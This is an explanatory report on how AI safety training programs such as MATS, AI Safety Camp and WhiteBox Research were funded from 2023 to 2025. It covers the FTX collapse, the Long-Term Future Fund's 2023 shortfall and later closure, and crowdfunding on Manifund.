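# Funding shortfalls and fundraising crises of AI safety training programs, 2023 to 2025

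## What are AI safety training programs, and who paid for them before FTX collapsed?

AI safety is a field of technical research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. AI safety training programs bring newcomers into the field. Most are small nonprofits or projects within one, and many developed around effective altruism, a movement whose members try to determine where money and careers do the most good. A handful of donors close to that movement provided most of the funding, including the charitable arm of FTX, a crypto exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Over the next three years, several programs had to ask the public for money to stay open.

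### Courses, camps and fellowships

The cheapest training programs are reading courses. The best-known is run by BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit. Small groups read set texts and discuss them online with a facilitator, so the money goes mainly on staff and facilitators. Other courses are closer to a summer school. ML Safety Scholars offered up to 100 students nine weeks of machine learning and safety topics on a grant of up to $490,000, or about $4,900 a place.

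Hackathons take far less of a participant's time. Apart Research, a nonprofit that later nearly closed, runs weekend hackathons where teams produce a small piece of research. These require organisers, judges and prize money. University groups run courses and events of this sort on campus, which mostly require organisers' time, rooms and food. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran hackathons and summer research programs, according to the ARM Fund, an AI safety grantmaker.

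AI Safety Camp is a part-time online program. Teams work for about three months, alongside a degree or a job, on a project proposed by a research lead. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, an appeal for donations, the organisers put the cost of a normal edition at $313,000. The budget was $2,000 for software, $126,000 for three organisers' salaries and $185,000 for stipends, at roughly $1,500 for each research lead and $1,000 for each team member. The organisers argued that working online lets them spend on people what other programs spend on venues and plane tickets.

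Mentored fellowships are among the more expensive training programs. The best known is MATS, which pairs junior researchers with experienced ones. It began at SERI as SERI MATS, and its early mentors included Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of DeepMind. Fellows work full time and in person, so the program has to cover living costs and workspace as well as talks, workshops and staff. One cohort in 2022 cost funders more than a million dollars.

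### Grants in place of fees

Almost none of these programs charges its participants, and some pay them, probably because the training offers little financial return. A commercial coding course can charge because its graduates expect a higher salary. An AI safety program asks people to test themselves in a small field, sometimes giving up a better-paid job, and the intended benefit, safer AI, goes to everybody else. A fee would also screen applicants for savings rather than ability. AI Safety Camp planned to give nearly three-fifths of its budget to participants, which fits this explanation.

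The remaining source of funding is grants, which are short. Even MATS, one of the most successful programs in the field, relied on a series of them, which its funders have published. Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker in the field, supported the program in November 2021 and again in April 2022, when it recommended $1,008,127 for the second cohort, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)*. In November 2022 it supported the third cohort with grants that it lists at $1,538,000. A further $1,240,840 followed for the fourth, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0*. The gaps between the first three decisions were five and seven months.

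Funders have sensible reasons to work this way. A program that has run once has little record to judge, and a grant for one cohort lets the funder look at the results before it pays for another. But the program's runway (the time it can operate on the money it already has) then seldom extends much past the current cohort. Organisers start raising money for the next round while they are still running this one, and if a funder disappears, the loss affects them within the year.

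Grants may be general support, which an organisation can spend as it chooses, or restricted funding, which the donor has tied to a named project or type of cost. A program whose money is restricted can be unable to keep its staff even with a healthy-looking bank balance. AI Safety Camp ran its ninth edition with $99,000 left from one funder, all of it earmarked for stipends, so it could pay its participants but not its organisers, who worked as volunteers.

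### The funders and how they connect

Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was the largest philanthropic source of AI safety money throughout this period. It relies mostly on Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), which investigates grants and recommends them to Good Ventures and other donors. Programs that applied to Open Philanthropy were mostly asking for Good Ventures' money, so the foundation's withdrawal from several areas in 2024 affected programs that had never dealt with it directly.

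The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of the donor-supported funds in EA Funds, worked on a smaller scale. It accepted applications all year from anyone, including individuals without an organisation. The fund paid out $12 million in 2022, according to Linch (2023), the forum name of LTFF fund manager Linchuan Zhang. One of that year's grants was $316,000 to SERI MATS in June, which Bergal's payout report *April 2023* (2023) listed among the fund's highlights. LTFF aimed partly to support people early, so that they could prepare to approach funders who make larger grants. The fund has since ended, and its managers explain their decision to step back and close it in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, spending down funds, and a new AI fund*. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page.

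The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grant process that mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2022, it gave roughly $18 million to AI safety and other work on the long-term future. The $99,000 that AI Safety Camp could spend only on stipends came from SFF.

Individual donors also mattered, though they gave modest sums. Many gave through LTFF, which in mid-2023 expected to receive about $700,000 from them over six months without any special fundraising effort. Others gave directly to programs, and later through Manifund, a website where projects post public requests for funding.

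A program could apply to several funders, but much of their money came from the same sources. Open Philanthropy supplied 40 percent of LTFF's funding in 2022, and LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal, worked at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn also gave to LTFF. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports $675,000 from him through SFF. MATS had grants from both Open Philanthropy and LTFF for its work in 2022, so its two sources of funding partly overlapped.

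### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, the FTX Future Fund was another very large source of funding. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had promised to give away most of his fortune, and his foundation launched the fund in February to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022).

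In a June update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76, worth $20 million, were for artificial intelligence. In about four months, the fund had committed more to AI alone than LTFF paid out for all purposes in 2022.

Much of this went through regrantors, people who were given a budget by the fund and chose which grants to make with it. More than 100 regrantors had budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The fund's staff checked each proposal mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and typically approved it within 72 hours. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants. The method suited newcomers, who often need a small sum quickly and would probably have been unknown to a central office. About two-thirds of all regrants were for less than $50,000.

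The fund had no category for AI safety training, so it is hard to say how much of its money went there. The clearest case is ML Safety Scholars, which received $490,000 from a regrantor. The fund also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety, and more than 30 grants for developing talent or changing careers, including $37,500 to Thomas Kwa for AI safety research. Its biggest educational grants had a broader aim. The Atlas Fellowship received $5 million for scholarships and a summer program for high school students, and Non-trivial Pursuits received $1 million to help students plan careers on the world's most pressing problems. By June 2022, the fund had committed around a million dollars to training without those two grants, or several times that with them. AI Safety Camp also received FTX money, though this does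 not appear in the fund's update.

### What stopped in November 2022

By 1 September the Future Fund had awarded $160 million. On 10 November, as FTX was failing, the fund's whole team resigned. The team wrote in an open letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, 2022).

An anonymous source in Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire* said that about $90 million of promised grants would never arrive. That is more than half the September total, although the two figures may not cover quite the same grants. The loss affected individuals as well as organisations. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reported that researchers at leading universities did not have the funds they had expected, and that a Cambridge student had dropped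 out because an FTX grant fell through.

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. A bankruptcy estate can try to recover payments the company made before it failed and share them among creditors, which is known as a clawback. In the FTX case, the payments most at risk were those made after about 11 August 2022, in the last three months before the bankruptcy. The estate could also challenge payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy, but such claims are harder to prove and tend to target large or irregular transfers. The risk also depended on who had sent the money. Some grants came from the FTX Foundation's own nonprofit corporation, which was not among the bankrupt entities at first, and others came from companies that were. A grantee might need to look up an old bank transfer to find out who had sent its grant.

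Some recipients returned all their FTX money. According to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruism projects, settled with the estate for $26,786,503, all that it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. About $2.5 million of the American part of that settlement related to the Atlas Fellowship and about $750,000 to LTFF, which had therefore received FTX money too. The repayment seems to have done little harm to either. A comment in *Habryka's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that it left Atlas with no shortfall, and Effective Ventures had arranged for the money to come from FTX funds or from donors who knew what they were paying for. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the nonprofit through which Open Philanthropy had funded the second MATS cohort, also returned all its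 FTX funds.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, decided on moral grounds to return its FTX grant and had done so by 2024. In *Funding from FTX*, ARC called this an easy decision for an organisation that had spent little of the money and had other supporters ready to replace it. ARC thought the decision was harder for groups that had already spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started.

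AI Safety Camp was in a weaker position. It froze $255,000 against a possible claim, about four-fifths of the cost of a normal edition by its own figures. In early 2023 it asked Open Philanthropy to replace the money, and Open Philanthropy declined. The camp's organisers knew of at least one other field-building organisation, which they did not name, that had also been turned down. Open Philanthropy did help some of those affected. It lists $753,162 for individual Future Fund grantees who needed to change their career plans, and it made separate grants to organisations.

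Many small grantees probably never had to repay anything. The estate's lawyers concluded that recovering the smallest donations would likely cost more than it brought in, according to *FTX examiner report*, a forum summary of the official investigation. By then the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. But the same summary mentions many recipients of less than $50,000 who got demand letters. The main American deadline for claims passed in November 2024, and the estate apparently did not seek to extend it. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, that should have ended the risk for anyone who had neither been sued by the estate nor agreed to extend the deadline, though grantees in other countries might face longer limits under their own law. So for two years, a cautious organisation had good reason not to spend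 money it badly needed.

An estimate from autumn 2023 put the overall loss at an average of several hundred million dollars a year in the years to come, across all the causes that effective altruists support. Open Philanthropy planned to give about $700 million in 2023. But the estimate measures the loss against what people in the movement had expected a year earlier to have. The Future Fund existed for less than nine months and never gave at anything like that rate for a full year. AI received about 15 percent of the fund's dollars up to June 2022, so most of the money would not have gone to AI safety, let alone to training.

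Still, people had started projects, left jobs and planned larger cohorts based on those expectations. When the fund disappeared, they applied to the remaining funders. LTFF, which always accepted applications, received more of them while its own donors were giving less, and by the summer of 2023 it was short of money.

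## Why did the Long-Term Future Fund run short in 2023, and who went unfunded?

Bergal reported that LTFF had $992,870.53 in reserve on 3 July 2023 and had been spending about $1 million a month, which left it about one month of funding. To save money, its managers had already put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants they had judged good enough to make.

Applications to LTFF rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023. The collapse of FTX explains only part of this growth, because applications nearly doubled in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund was making grants for most of the year. Bergal had also replaced three fixed application rounds a year with year-round applications.

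Meanwhile, donations were falling. Zhang, who posts as Linch, wrote a public appeal for the fund with Caleb Parikh, the project lead of EA Funds. They blamed much of the decline on the FTX crash and the funding gaps it had left at other organisations, which were now competing for the same donors. They thought a poor year for technology shares and cryptocurrency had also contributed.

Reports of LTFF's earlier spending differ. Linch gave a figure of $12 million for 2022, but Bergal reported $12.16 million for the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023, of which the fund spent about $2 million in the last two months. Parikh's rougher figure of $10 million for 2022 is therefore probably closer. Open Philanthropy provided 40 percent of the fund's income that year according to Linch and about 45 percent according to Bergal, so it probably contributed between $4 million and $5 million.

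### From a fixed grant to a match

In August 2023, EA Funds announced that it was separating from Open Philanthropy, with which it had become closely entangled. Bergal chaired LTFF and Max Daniel chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund for projects that build up effective altruism, while both worked at Open Philanthropy. Claire Zabel, who supervised them there, sat on the board of Effective Ventures and regularly advised Parikh. Open Philanthropy paid all of EA Funds' running costs and provided much of the money for its grants.

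Parikh wanted small projects to depend less on a single funder and to feel freer to disagree with it. A project that Open Philanthropy had rejected could hardly count on an independent second opinion from a fund whose chair worked there. EA Funds also hoped to support work that Open Philanthropy considered less promising. Under the old arrangement, a donor's gift might also add nothing to LTFF's budget, because Open Philanthropy could cut its own grant by the same amount and spend the money elsewhere.

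Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed the first steps earlier that year. Zabel wrote that they aimed to make the funds less dependent on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them, while giving them time to find other supporters. Open Philanthropy wanted some protection against its own blind spots, but it also wanted to save money for the projects it rated most highly. Zabel warned donors not to read the new arrangement as a strong endorsement. According to Linch, Open Philanthropy also wanted looser ties partly to limit the risk to its reputation.

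Open Philanthropy's earlier support had included two grants totalling $7,783,000 over two years for LTFF and its sister fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support*. Under the new arrangement, Open Philanthropy would match donations, giving $2 for every $1 from other donors, for six months and up to $3.5 million per fund. It would not match the very largest donors, since that might have made the funds more dependent on existing major funders.

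A full match from Open Philanthropy would bring LTFF $3.5 million in six months, compared with the $2 million to $2.5 million that Open Philanthropy's 2022 support works out to over the same period. But the donations LTFF expected would bring in only $1.4 million in matching funds. Unless it found new donors quickly, LTFF stood to lose a third or more of the income from its largest supporter, just as its reserves were running out. Open Philanthropy had made no commitment beyond the six months.

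### How much the fund needed to raise

In the August announcement, Parikh estimated that LTFF needed $1.27 million in additional donations over six months. The public appeal that followed put the figure at $2 million. Most of the difference came from the cap on the match.

Parikh started from the fund's goal of giving away $1 million a month, or $6 million over six months. Expected donations of $720,000 would become $2.16 million with matching, leaving a gap of $3.84 million. Parikh divided this gap by three to get the further donations needed, $1.28 million, which assumed that Open Philanthropy would add two dollars for each of those too. But total donations would then have been about $2 million, requiring a match of about $4 million, and Open Philanthropy had offered $3.5 million. The fund would have ended up about $500,000 short.

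The appeal corrected this and added $200,000 for running costs. The fund now wanted $6.2 million. Matching would turn the expected $0.7 million in donations into $2.1 million, leaving a gap of $4.1 million. Another $1.05 million in donations would use up the remaining $2.1 million of the match, and together they would cover $3.15 million of the gap. The last $0.95 million would have to come from donors without matching, so the fund needed $2 million in donations beyond what it already expected.

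| | August announcement | Public appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Target for six months | $6.0M | $6.2M |
| Expected donations | $0.72M | $0.70M |
| Expected donations with matching | $2.16M | $2.10M |
| Remaining gap | $3.84M | $4.10M |
| Extra donations needed | $1.27M | $2.00M |
| Total match this would require | about $4.0M | $3.5M (the cap) |

In July, the fund had one month's reserves. By 13 September, it had received or been firmly promised about $1.1 million, worth $3.3 million with matching. This was just over half the goal, enough to spend about $550,000 a month. Linch judged that the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months, though it could still make good use of more.

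Donations then slowed. By November, donors had given about $1.28 million of the $1.75 million needed to use up the match, and they gave the rest by 21 December, with more than a month of the matching period left. This brought LTFF's total to at least $5.25 million including the match, or about 85 percent of its goal, not counting any gifts that did not qualify for matching.

### What a higher bar meant for applicants

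A funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. LTFF expressed its bar as a score. Zhang and Parikh (2023) explained in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* that one fund manager investigated each application and rated it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add their own ratings, and the fund made the grant if the average was above the bar. The bar rose from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and to 2.9 in July 2023.

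These scores were rough because managers carefully rated only the applications close to the bar. Raising the bar from 2.5 to 2.9 therefore does not mean that a grant had to be 16 percent better. Bergal estimated that even the first increase, to 2.5, would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants that the fund made earlier in 2022.

To show donors what their money would fund, Zhang and Parikh combined real applications into fictional ones and sorted them by how much LTFF would need to raise to fund them. With $1 million over six months, LTFF could give a physics PhD student $7,500 to spend four months moving into AI safety. With $5 million, it could also pay a recent master's graduate $75,000 to work with a senior researcher for nine months. With $7.5 million, it could also fund a computer science PhD whose earlier grant for learning about machine learning safety had produced little. The bar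 of 2.9 fell between the $1 million and $5 million levels, so the physics student would probably have received a grant, but the master's graduate might not have.

Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant: a student or recent graduate of a leading university, with some evidence of interest in the field but no exceptional achievements. This applicant might want to spend six to twelve months on a project that a well-known mentor liked but the fund's managers did not. Others wanted to take an introductory course, or to read and decide which risks mattered most. The median application of this kind would have just passed the bar of 2.0 and fallen slightly below 2.5. It had little chance at 2.9. The higher bar therefore particularly affected beginners, who had the least work to show.

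The fund's managers were still interested in the people they were turning away. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who worked on evaluating AI models at ARC Evals, read a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, and concluded that the fund "could sure use an extra $2-3m in funding". The fund had approved a similar share of applications before the shortage, but by then it was on course to approve far fewer.

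*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports what the fund did over the following eleven months. The table compares its figures with Bergal's.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 16 months | 11 months |
| Paid out | $12.16M | $5.36M |
| Paid out per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Average grant | $37,000 | $38,000 |
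| Share of applications approved | 37.4% | 19.3% |

LTFF paid out less in those eleven months than it had hoped to give in six. It approved 159 of 825 applications. At the earlier approval rate it would have approved about 309, so roughly 150 people and projects may have gone unfunded because money was short. This estimate assumes the applications were as good as before. Zhang and Parikh thought in August that the applications were unusually good, in which case the true number could be higher.

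The average grant hardly changed, so the fund saved money by turning more applicants away. Some readers of its posts would have preferred smaller grants. One argued for supporting fourteen researchers in instalments rather than ten with the full sum up front, and a volunteer organiser would rather have had 30 percent of a budget than nothing. Zhang replied that living on a twelve-month grant was already difficult, and that with three-month grants, some researchers would leave for universities or companies and many others would spend much of their time looking for jobs. Parikh worried about pushing applicants into deals they didn't want but felt unable to refuse. The fund sometimes offered less than people asked for, but many applicants had better-paid alternatives, and even a 20 percent cut could make a grant unattractive.

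For some applicants, the outcome depended on when they applied. The fund's bar for grants peaked around September 2023. In November, Parikh and Zhang published fictionalised versions of the most promising applications the fund had recently rejected. One came from a software engineer with seven years' experience who wanted $50,000 for a six-month move into AI safety, and another from a recent master's graduate who needed $7,000 to turn research on how AI models learn social norms into a paper. By the following spring, the bar had returned to about its early 2023 level, and Zhang and colleagues expected the fund to narrowly accept applications like these.

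LTFF also turned down the organisations AI Safety Camp and Apart Research. The person who closed AI Safety Support, another field-building group, cited their experience with EA Funds as a significant reason for closing it.

### Graduates looking for their next grant

Mentored fellowships such as MATS support people for a few months, which may be enough time to start a research project but not to finish it or find a job. In the summer of 2023, many SERI MATS participants applied to LTFF for money to continue their work.

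Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager who also ran the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, said these applications were of higher quality than usual and could not wait. Habryka expected larger donors to step in by December, but someone whose stipend ended in the summer might have taken another job by then. Habryka thought the next $430,000 in donations, or $1.3 million with matching, would pay for some of the best grants LTFF had been able to make in years, but had reservations about the fund and was unsure whether it should raise more than about $2 million.

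The shortfall was partly a coordination problem. Open Philanthropy's grants to MATS helped train more researchers, many of whom then applied to LTFF. Its decision to replace LTFF's fixed grant with a match made funding for those researchers less certain. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but funding a larger cohort also increases the need for grants a few months later.

Demand for LTFF grants continued after the shortage. In late 2024, more than two-thirds of each MATS cohort usually applied to the fund, and many of these applications were competitive, according to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an appeal by one of its managers. By then LTFF was making fewer grants to people at the very start of their careers, partly because BlueDot Impact and MATS offered them a more structured way into the field. It preferred people who had already trained or were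 moving from established careers elsewhere. A growing share of its grantees came to LTFF after a training program rather than instead of one.

Nobody seems to have systematically tracked the applicants the fund rejected. Based on conversations, Chan suspected that some went to AI companies, and knew of people who were interviewing for teams at Anthropic that work on making AI more capable. They wanted a reasonably secure job close to safety work, and few others were available. Chan said this partly in reply to a reader who claimed to be ready to give $300,000 to $400,000 but feared that money for AI safety ended up speeding up AI development. If Chan was right, withholding the money could also speed it up.

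LTFF paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith's team used sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding features inside a language model that people can interpret. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers whom LTFF had funded to work on this technique. They joined to continue research on understanding models rather than making them more powerful. The grants seem to have kept them in the field until an employer could judge their work, which is what a follow-on grant should do.

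### Recovery, delays and closure

LTFF was out of immediate danger by early 2024, but its organisation remained fragile. Bergal had planned to step down as chair by the end of October 2023, and the fund advertised for a full-time replacement. Parikh became interim chair while still running EA Funds, and held the role into the following spring. Zhang joined EA Funds full-time to work mainly on LTFF. The managers also started the ARM Fund to reach donors who cared about AI but not about effective altruism. It is limited to AI risks and opened in December 2023, according to ARM Fund's *Grants*.

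More donations alone could not speed up the fund's decisions. From January 2022 to April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer. Some waited far longer, and the average over the fund's whole history was 54 days. Bergal attributed the delays mainly to the fund's structure. Most managers worked on LTFF three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and after FTX collapsed they had more applications and harder choices. In 2023 the fund hoped to cut the median wait to about two weeks and answer 95 percent of applicants within four weeks.

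The Long-Term Future Fund moved away from that goal in December 2024, when it announced a trial return to fixed rounds. People who applied by 15 February 2025 would hear by the end of March and should receive their money by the end of April. This was more predictable, but someone who applied in December could wait three months for a decision. Urgent applications could go through a faster process with a substantially higher bar. The fund also wanted to reconsider its overall funding bar because it saw more good projects competing for scarcer, more restricted money.

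The fund faced further interruptions in 2025, as Effective Ventures was winding down and its projects had to find new legal homes. In February, a reader commenting on the Long-Term Future Fund (2024) announcement pointed out that the application page ruled out any grant running beyond 31 August. EA Funds then decided to merge with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, by Caleb, Zach and Oscar, announced that the funds would process no new grants in June or July. Anyone who applied after 9 May would have to wait until at least August, a long wait for anyone whose fellowship ended that spring.

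Even well-organised projects could miss out on funding. In late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* included, as a borderline case, a fictionalised request for $50,000 from a group developing AI safety talent in Southeast Asia. The group had grown from 20 active members to more than 250 and had run ten technical workshops.

LTFF probably never returned to its 2022 level of spending. By the time of the merger, Open Philanthropy was paying EA Funds' running costs but no longer contributing to its grants. The late 2024 appeal argued that LTFF needed well over $1 million a year to be worthwhile, whereas in 2023 the fund had aimed to spend $1 million a month. Although this compares a minimum with an ideal, the difference suggests that LTFF's managers had lowered their expectations.

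The fund's lifetime total supports the same conclusion. EA Funds put it at just under $35 million since 2017, across more than 820 grants. The fund granted about $17.5 million of that between January 2022 and March 2024, and another $2.7 million in 2019 and 2020. The remainder would average at most about $520,000 a month from April 2024 until the fund closed, even if it had given nothing in 2017, 2018 and 2021. It did make grants in those years, so the true average must have been lower, perhaps much lower.

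EA Funds announced the closure on 11 August 2026, the same day it launched the successor fund, according to *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). In the closing announcement, Parikh explained that other funders had begun to make many grants for technical research and career changes, and that LTFF's managers had other work they thought more valuable. Parikh also found that some of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals, companies and projects close to politics, created legal or reputational risks for CEA. Parikh did not give lack of money as a reason, and the fund's accounts support this, since they show about $3.7 million left, nearly four times its reserves in July 2023.

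The old managers were to direct about three-quarters of that money, $2.8 million, to existing applicants and similar projects. They planned to distribute much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform from Habryka on which several donors share the work of choosing projects and split the cost. Its target for the first round was about $20 million, according to *Lightcone Commons*. The remaining $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and takes applications all year. Its grants will typically be below $150,000, and it also plans to support people who are just starting out. The fund opened with about as much money as LTFF had in reserve in July 2023, and immediately began asking donors for more.

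## How does public fundraising on Manifund work, and what did smaller programs raise there?

Programs that LTFF turned down, or that wanted a second source of funding, could ask the public for money. One place to do so was Manifund, a charity that launched its website in 2023 and describes the site's open section as a Kickstarter for charitable projects. Small training programs used it from the start, but most raised far less there than they asked for.

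### From proposal to payment

Anyone can post a funding request on Manifund. According to Manifund's published steps, organisers describe their project, set a deadline and the minimum funding they need, and sign a grant agreement with the terms of any money they receive. The proposal and the comments below it are public, and donors use the comments to ask questions and explain their decisions.

Donors respond with offers, which work like pledges. If the offers reach the project's minimum before the deadline, the project gets the money; otherwise, the offers lapse. Manifund staff also check that each grant is genuine, legal and in line with the charity's mission. They then credit the money to the project's account on the site, and the organisers withdraw it. A project that has reached its minimum can keep collecting towards a higher goal.

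The funding minimum protects donors from paying for a course that raises too little money to run. But organisers who set a high minimum risk getting nothing. Some avoid this problem by listing what they would do with different amounts. Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, for example, sets out four versions of the camp, costing from $15,000 to $300,000.

Regrantors can offer to fund any request, using budgets that larger donors have provided, and can also approach people who haven't applied. In either case the regrantor only recommends a grant, and Manifund makes the final decision. At the end of 2023, several regrantors rushed to use up their budgets and together offered more than Manifund had. Manifund had to refuse two grants that it would normally have approved, and later apologised to the applicants for what it called a pretty bad experience.

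Manifund has also tried to give small donors more influence. In August 2024, it announced a $200,000 round for community projects in effective altruism. Participants could each direct between $100 and $800 to projects that had helped them, and their choices determined how Manifund would divide another $100,000 in matching money. The match used quadratic funding, which rewards a project for having many donors. The standard formula adds the square roots of the gifts and squares the total, so four gifts of $100 count as (10 + 10 + 10 + 10)², or 1,600, while a single gift of $400 counts as 400. The organisers then scale these results to fit the money available. In principle, this suits courses and local groups, which tend to have many grateful alumni who can only give small amounts.

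### Where the regrantors' budgets came from

An anonymous donor, whom Manifund's founders call D, supplied nearly four-fifths of the money for the first regranting budgets. D had liked the FTX Future Fund's regranting program and wanted to pay for something similar. After meeting the founders in May 2023, D put up about $1.5 million and chose five well-known experts, who could each give away up to about $400,000. Manifund wanted a larger and more varied group, so it added 11 people, some of whom had never made a grant, with around $50,000 each. It paid for these budgets mainly out of a general support grant from SFF. In total, D's regrantors had $1.4 million and Manifund's had $400,000.

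Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, made nine grants, and Manifund increased Hubinger's budget during the year to encourage more. Most of the other large regrantors were less active. In its review of the year, Manifund concluded that these regrantors were busy and that $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time.

A commenter on the launch announcement objected that a $50,000 regranting budget had gone to Manifund co-founder Austin Chen's partner, who had no record as a grantmaker. Chen replied that he and his partner were married, both worked on the site, and had budgets mainly so they could test it as users. The commenter found the arrangement more acceptable after this explanation, but still a little odd.

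It is less clear who paid for regranting in 2024. D had been open to renewing the program, but Manifund did not treat renewal as settled in its review. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public record of the program, lists $5.1 million in regrants, including $2.0 million between April 2025 and June 2026. Regrantors gave about $1.9 million in 2023, which leaves roughly $1.2 million for 2024 and the first months of 2025.

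Manifund (2025) announced that it had raised $2.25 million from unnamed donors for that year's program, and that its first ten regrantors would each have at least $100,000. It looked for people with good judgement and at least five spare hours a month, and mostly avoided professional grantmakers. It also asked large donors to add 5 percent for its running costs. Thirteen regrantors gave away about $2 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). For 2026, the charity hoped to raise $5 million, enough to give 15 experienced regrantors $200,000 each and 20 newer ones $50,000 each, with about $1 million left over. It also began inviting people who could fund their own budgets, including employees of AI companies, to become regrantors (Manifund, *Why self fund your regranting*).

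### WhiteBox Research's two requests

WhiteBox Research, a small group in Manila, used Manifund twice, with very different results. It trains people in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Its founders argued that Southeast Asia had almost no such programs and that Manila was a cheap place to run one, with furnished one-bedroom flats costing $250 to $400 a month.

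In WhiteBox Research's *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila*, posted around August 2023, three founders asked for $73,460 to work part-time for nine months. They put the minimum for a six-month version at $34,700 but said they would accept any amount. They raised $12,420, which they would not have received if the $34,700 minimum had been binding. Renan Araujo, one of the smaller regrantors, gave $12,000 of this and hoped others would add at least $23,000, but other donors on Manifund added only $420.

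The rest of the money came from LTFF, which approved $61,460 in November and later made a second grant. WhiteBox spent the Manifund money on about a month of the founders' salaries, some of a teaching assistant's time, and early costs such as a retreat and room hire. It received 53 applications for its first cohort and accepted 13 people, 10 of whom went on to the research phase.

In the summer of 2024, WhiteBox Research asked for $136,240 to run a second cohort of its training, or $86,400 for a smaller version. Its participants had rated their likelihood of recommending the training at 9.5 out of 10, and four of them had taken third place in an Apart Research hackathon. Its published forecasts included a 75 percent chance that at least one participant would win a place, job or grant elsewhere in AI safety by the end of the year. WhiteBox's co-founder reported on Manifund's *Brian Tan* page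 that donors gave $2,005, which covered part of one month's salaries. The second cohort still went ahead, so WhiteBox must have found other money or managed with much less.

WhiteBox's second request raised less than its first despite the program's better record, most likely because no regrantor funded the second one. Araujo had supplied 97 percent of the first total, and without a similar gift, WhiteBox had only small donors to rely on.

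### What other programs raised

The table compares WhiteBox with other training programs and regional groups. It includes STARA, a proposed research accelerator in Singapore, and, for comparison, MATS, whose 2023 request is one of the largest by a training program. The last five rows come from Manifund's record of regrants between April 2025 and June 2026, and cover groups whose names identify them as a course, residency, fellowship or local organisation. That record leaves out requests that no regrantor supported, so the sample overstates how generous Manifund was. It also omits gifts from other donors and fundraising targets, so the table shows a dash in place of each missing target.

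| Request | Date | Minimum and goal | Raised | Largest known gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 2023 | — | $190,000 | $150,000 (Tristan Hume) |
| WhiteBox, first cohort | August 2023 | $34,700; $73,460 | $12,420 | $12,000 (Renan Araujo) |
| WhiteBox, second cohort | Summer 2024 | $86,400; $136,240 | $2,005 | — |
| STARA | — | $15,304; no fixed goal | No regrant in the 2025 cycle | — |
| AI Safety Los Angeles | August 2025 | — | $3,000 from regrantors | $3,000 (Ryan Kidd) |
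| Groundless Alignment Residency | October 2025 | — | $15,000 from regrantors | $15,000 (Richard Ngo) |
| PIBBSS | December 2025 | — | $25,000 from regrantors | $25,000 (Gavin Leech) |
| Safe AI Germany | March 2026 | — | $5,000 from regrantors | $5,000 (Austin Chen) |
| Ambitious AI Alignment Seminar | March 2026 | — | $5,000 from regrantors | $5,000 (Richard Ngo) |

Donors met less than a fifth of the goal in each of the three requests where the full goal is known. WhiteBox raised 17 percent of its goal the first time and 1.5 percent the second. AI Safety Camp, a much older program, had raised $45,115 of its $300,000 goal for its eleventh edition, or 15 percent. Three requests are too few to establish a typical figure.

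Large gifts from one or two regrantors account for most of the money. Hume, an Anthropic employee, gave almost four-fifths of what MATS raised, and Hubinger and six other donors gave the remaining $40,000. The same was true of Manifund as a whole in 2023, when about forty members of the public gave $95,000 to projects that had posted requests. That was an average of less than $2,400 per donor and about 5 percent of all grant money on the site. Projects posted 150 requests that year, and Manifund made 54 grants. Some of those grants went to people regrantors had approached, so well over 60 percent of the requests must have ended the year without funding.

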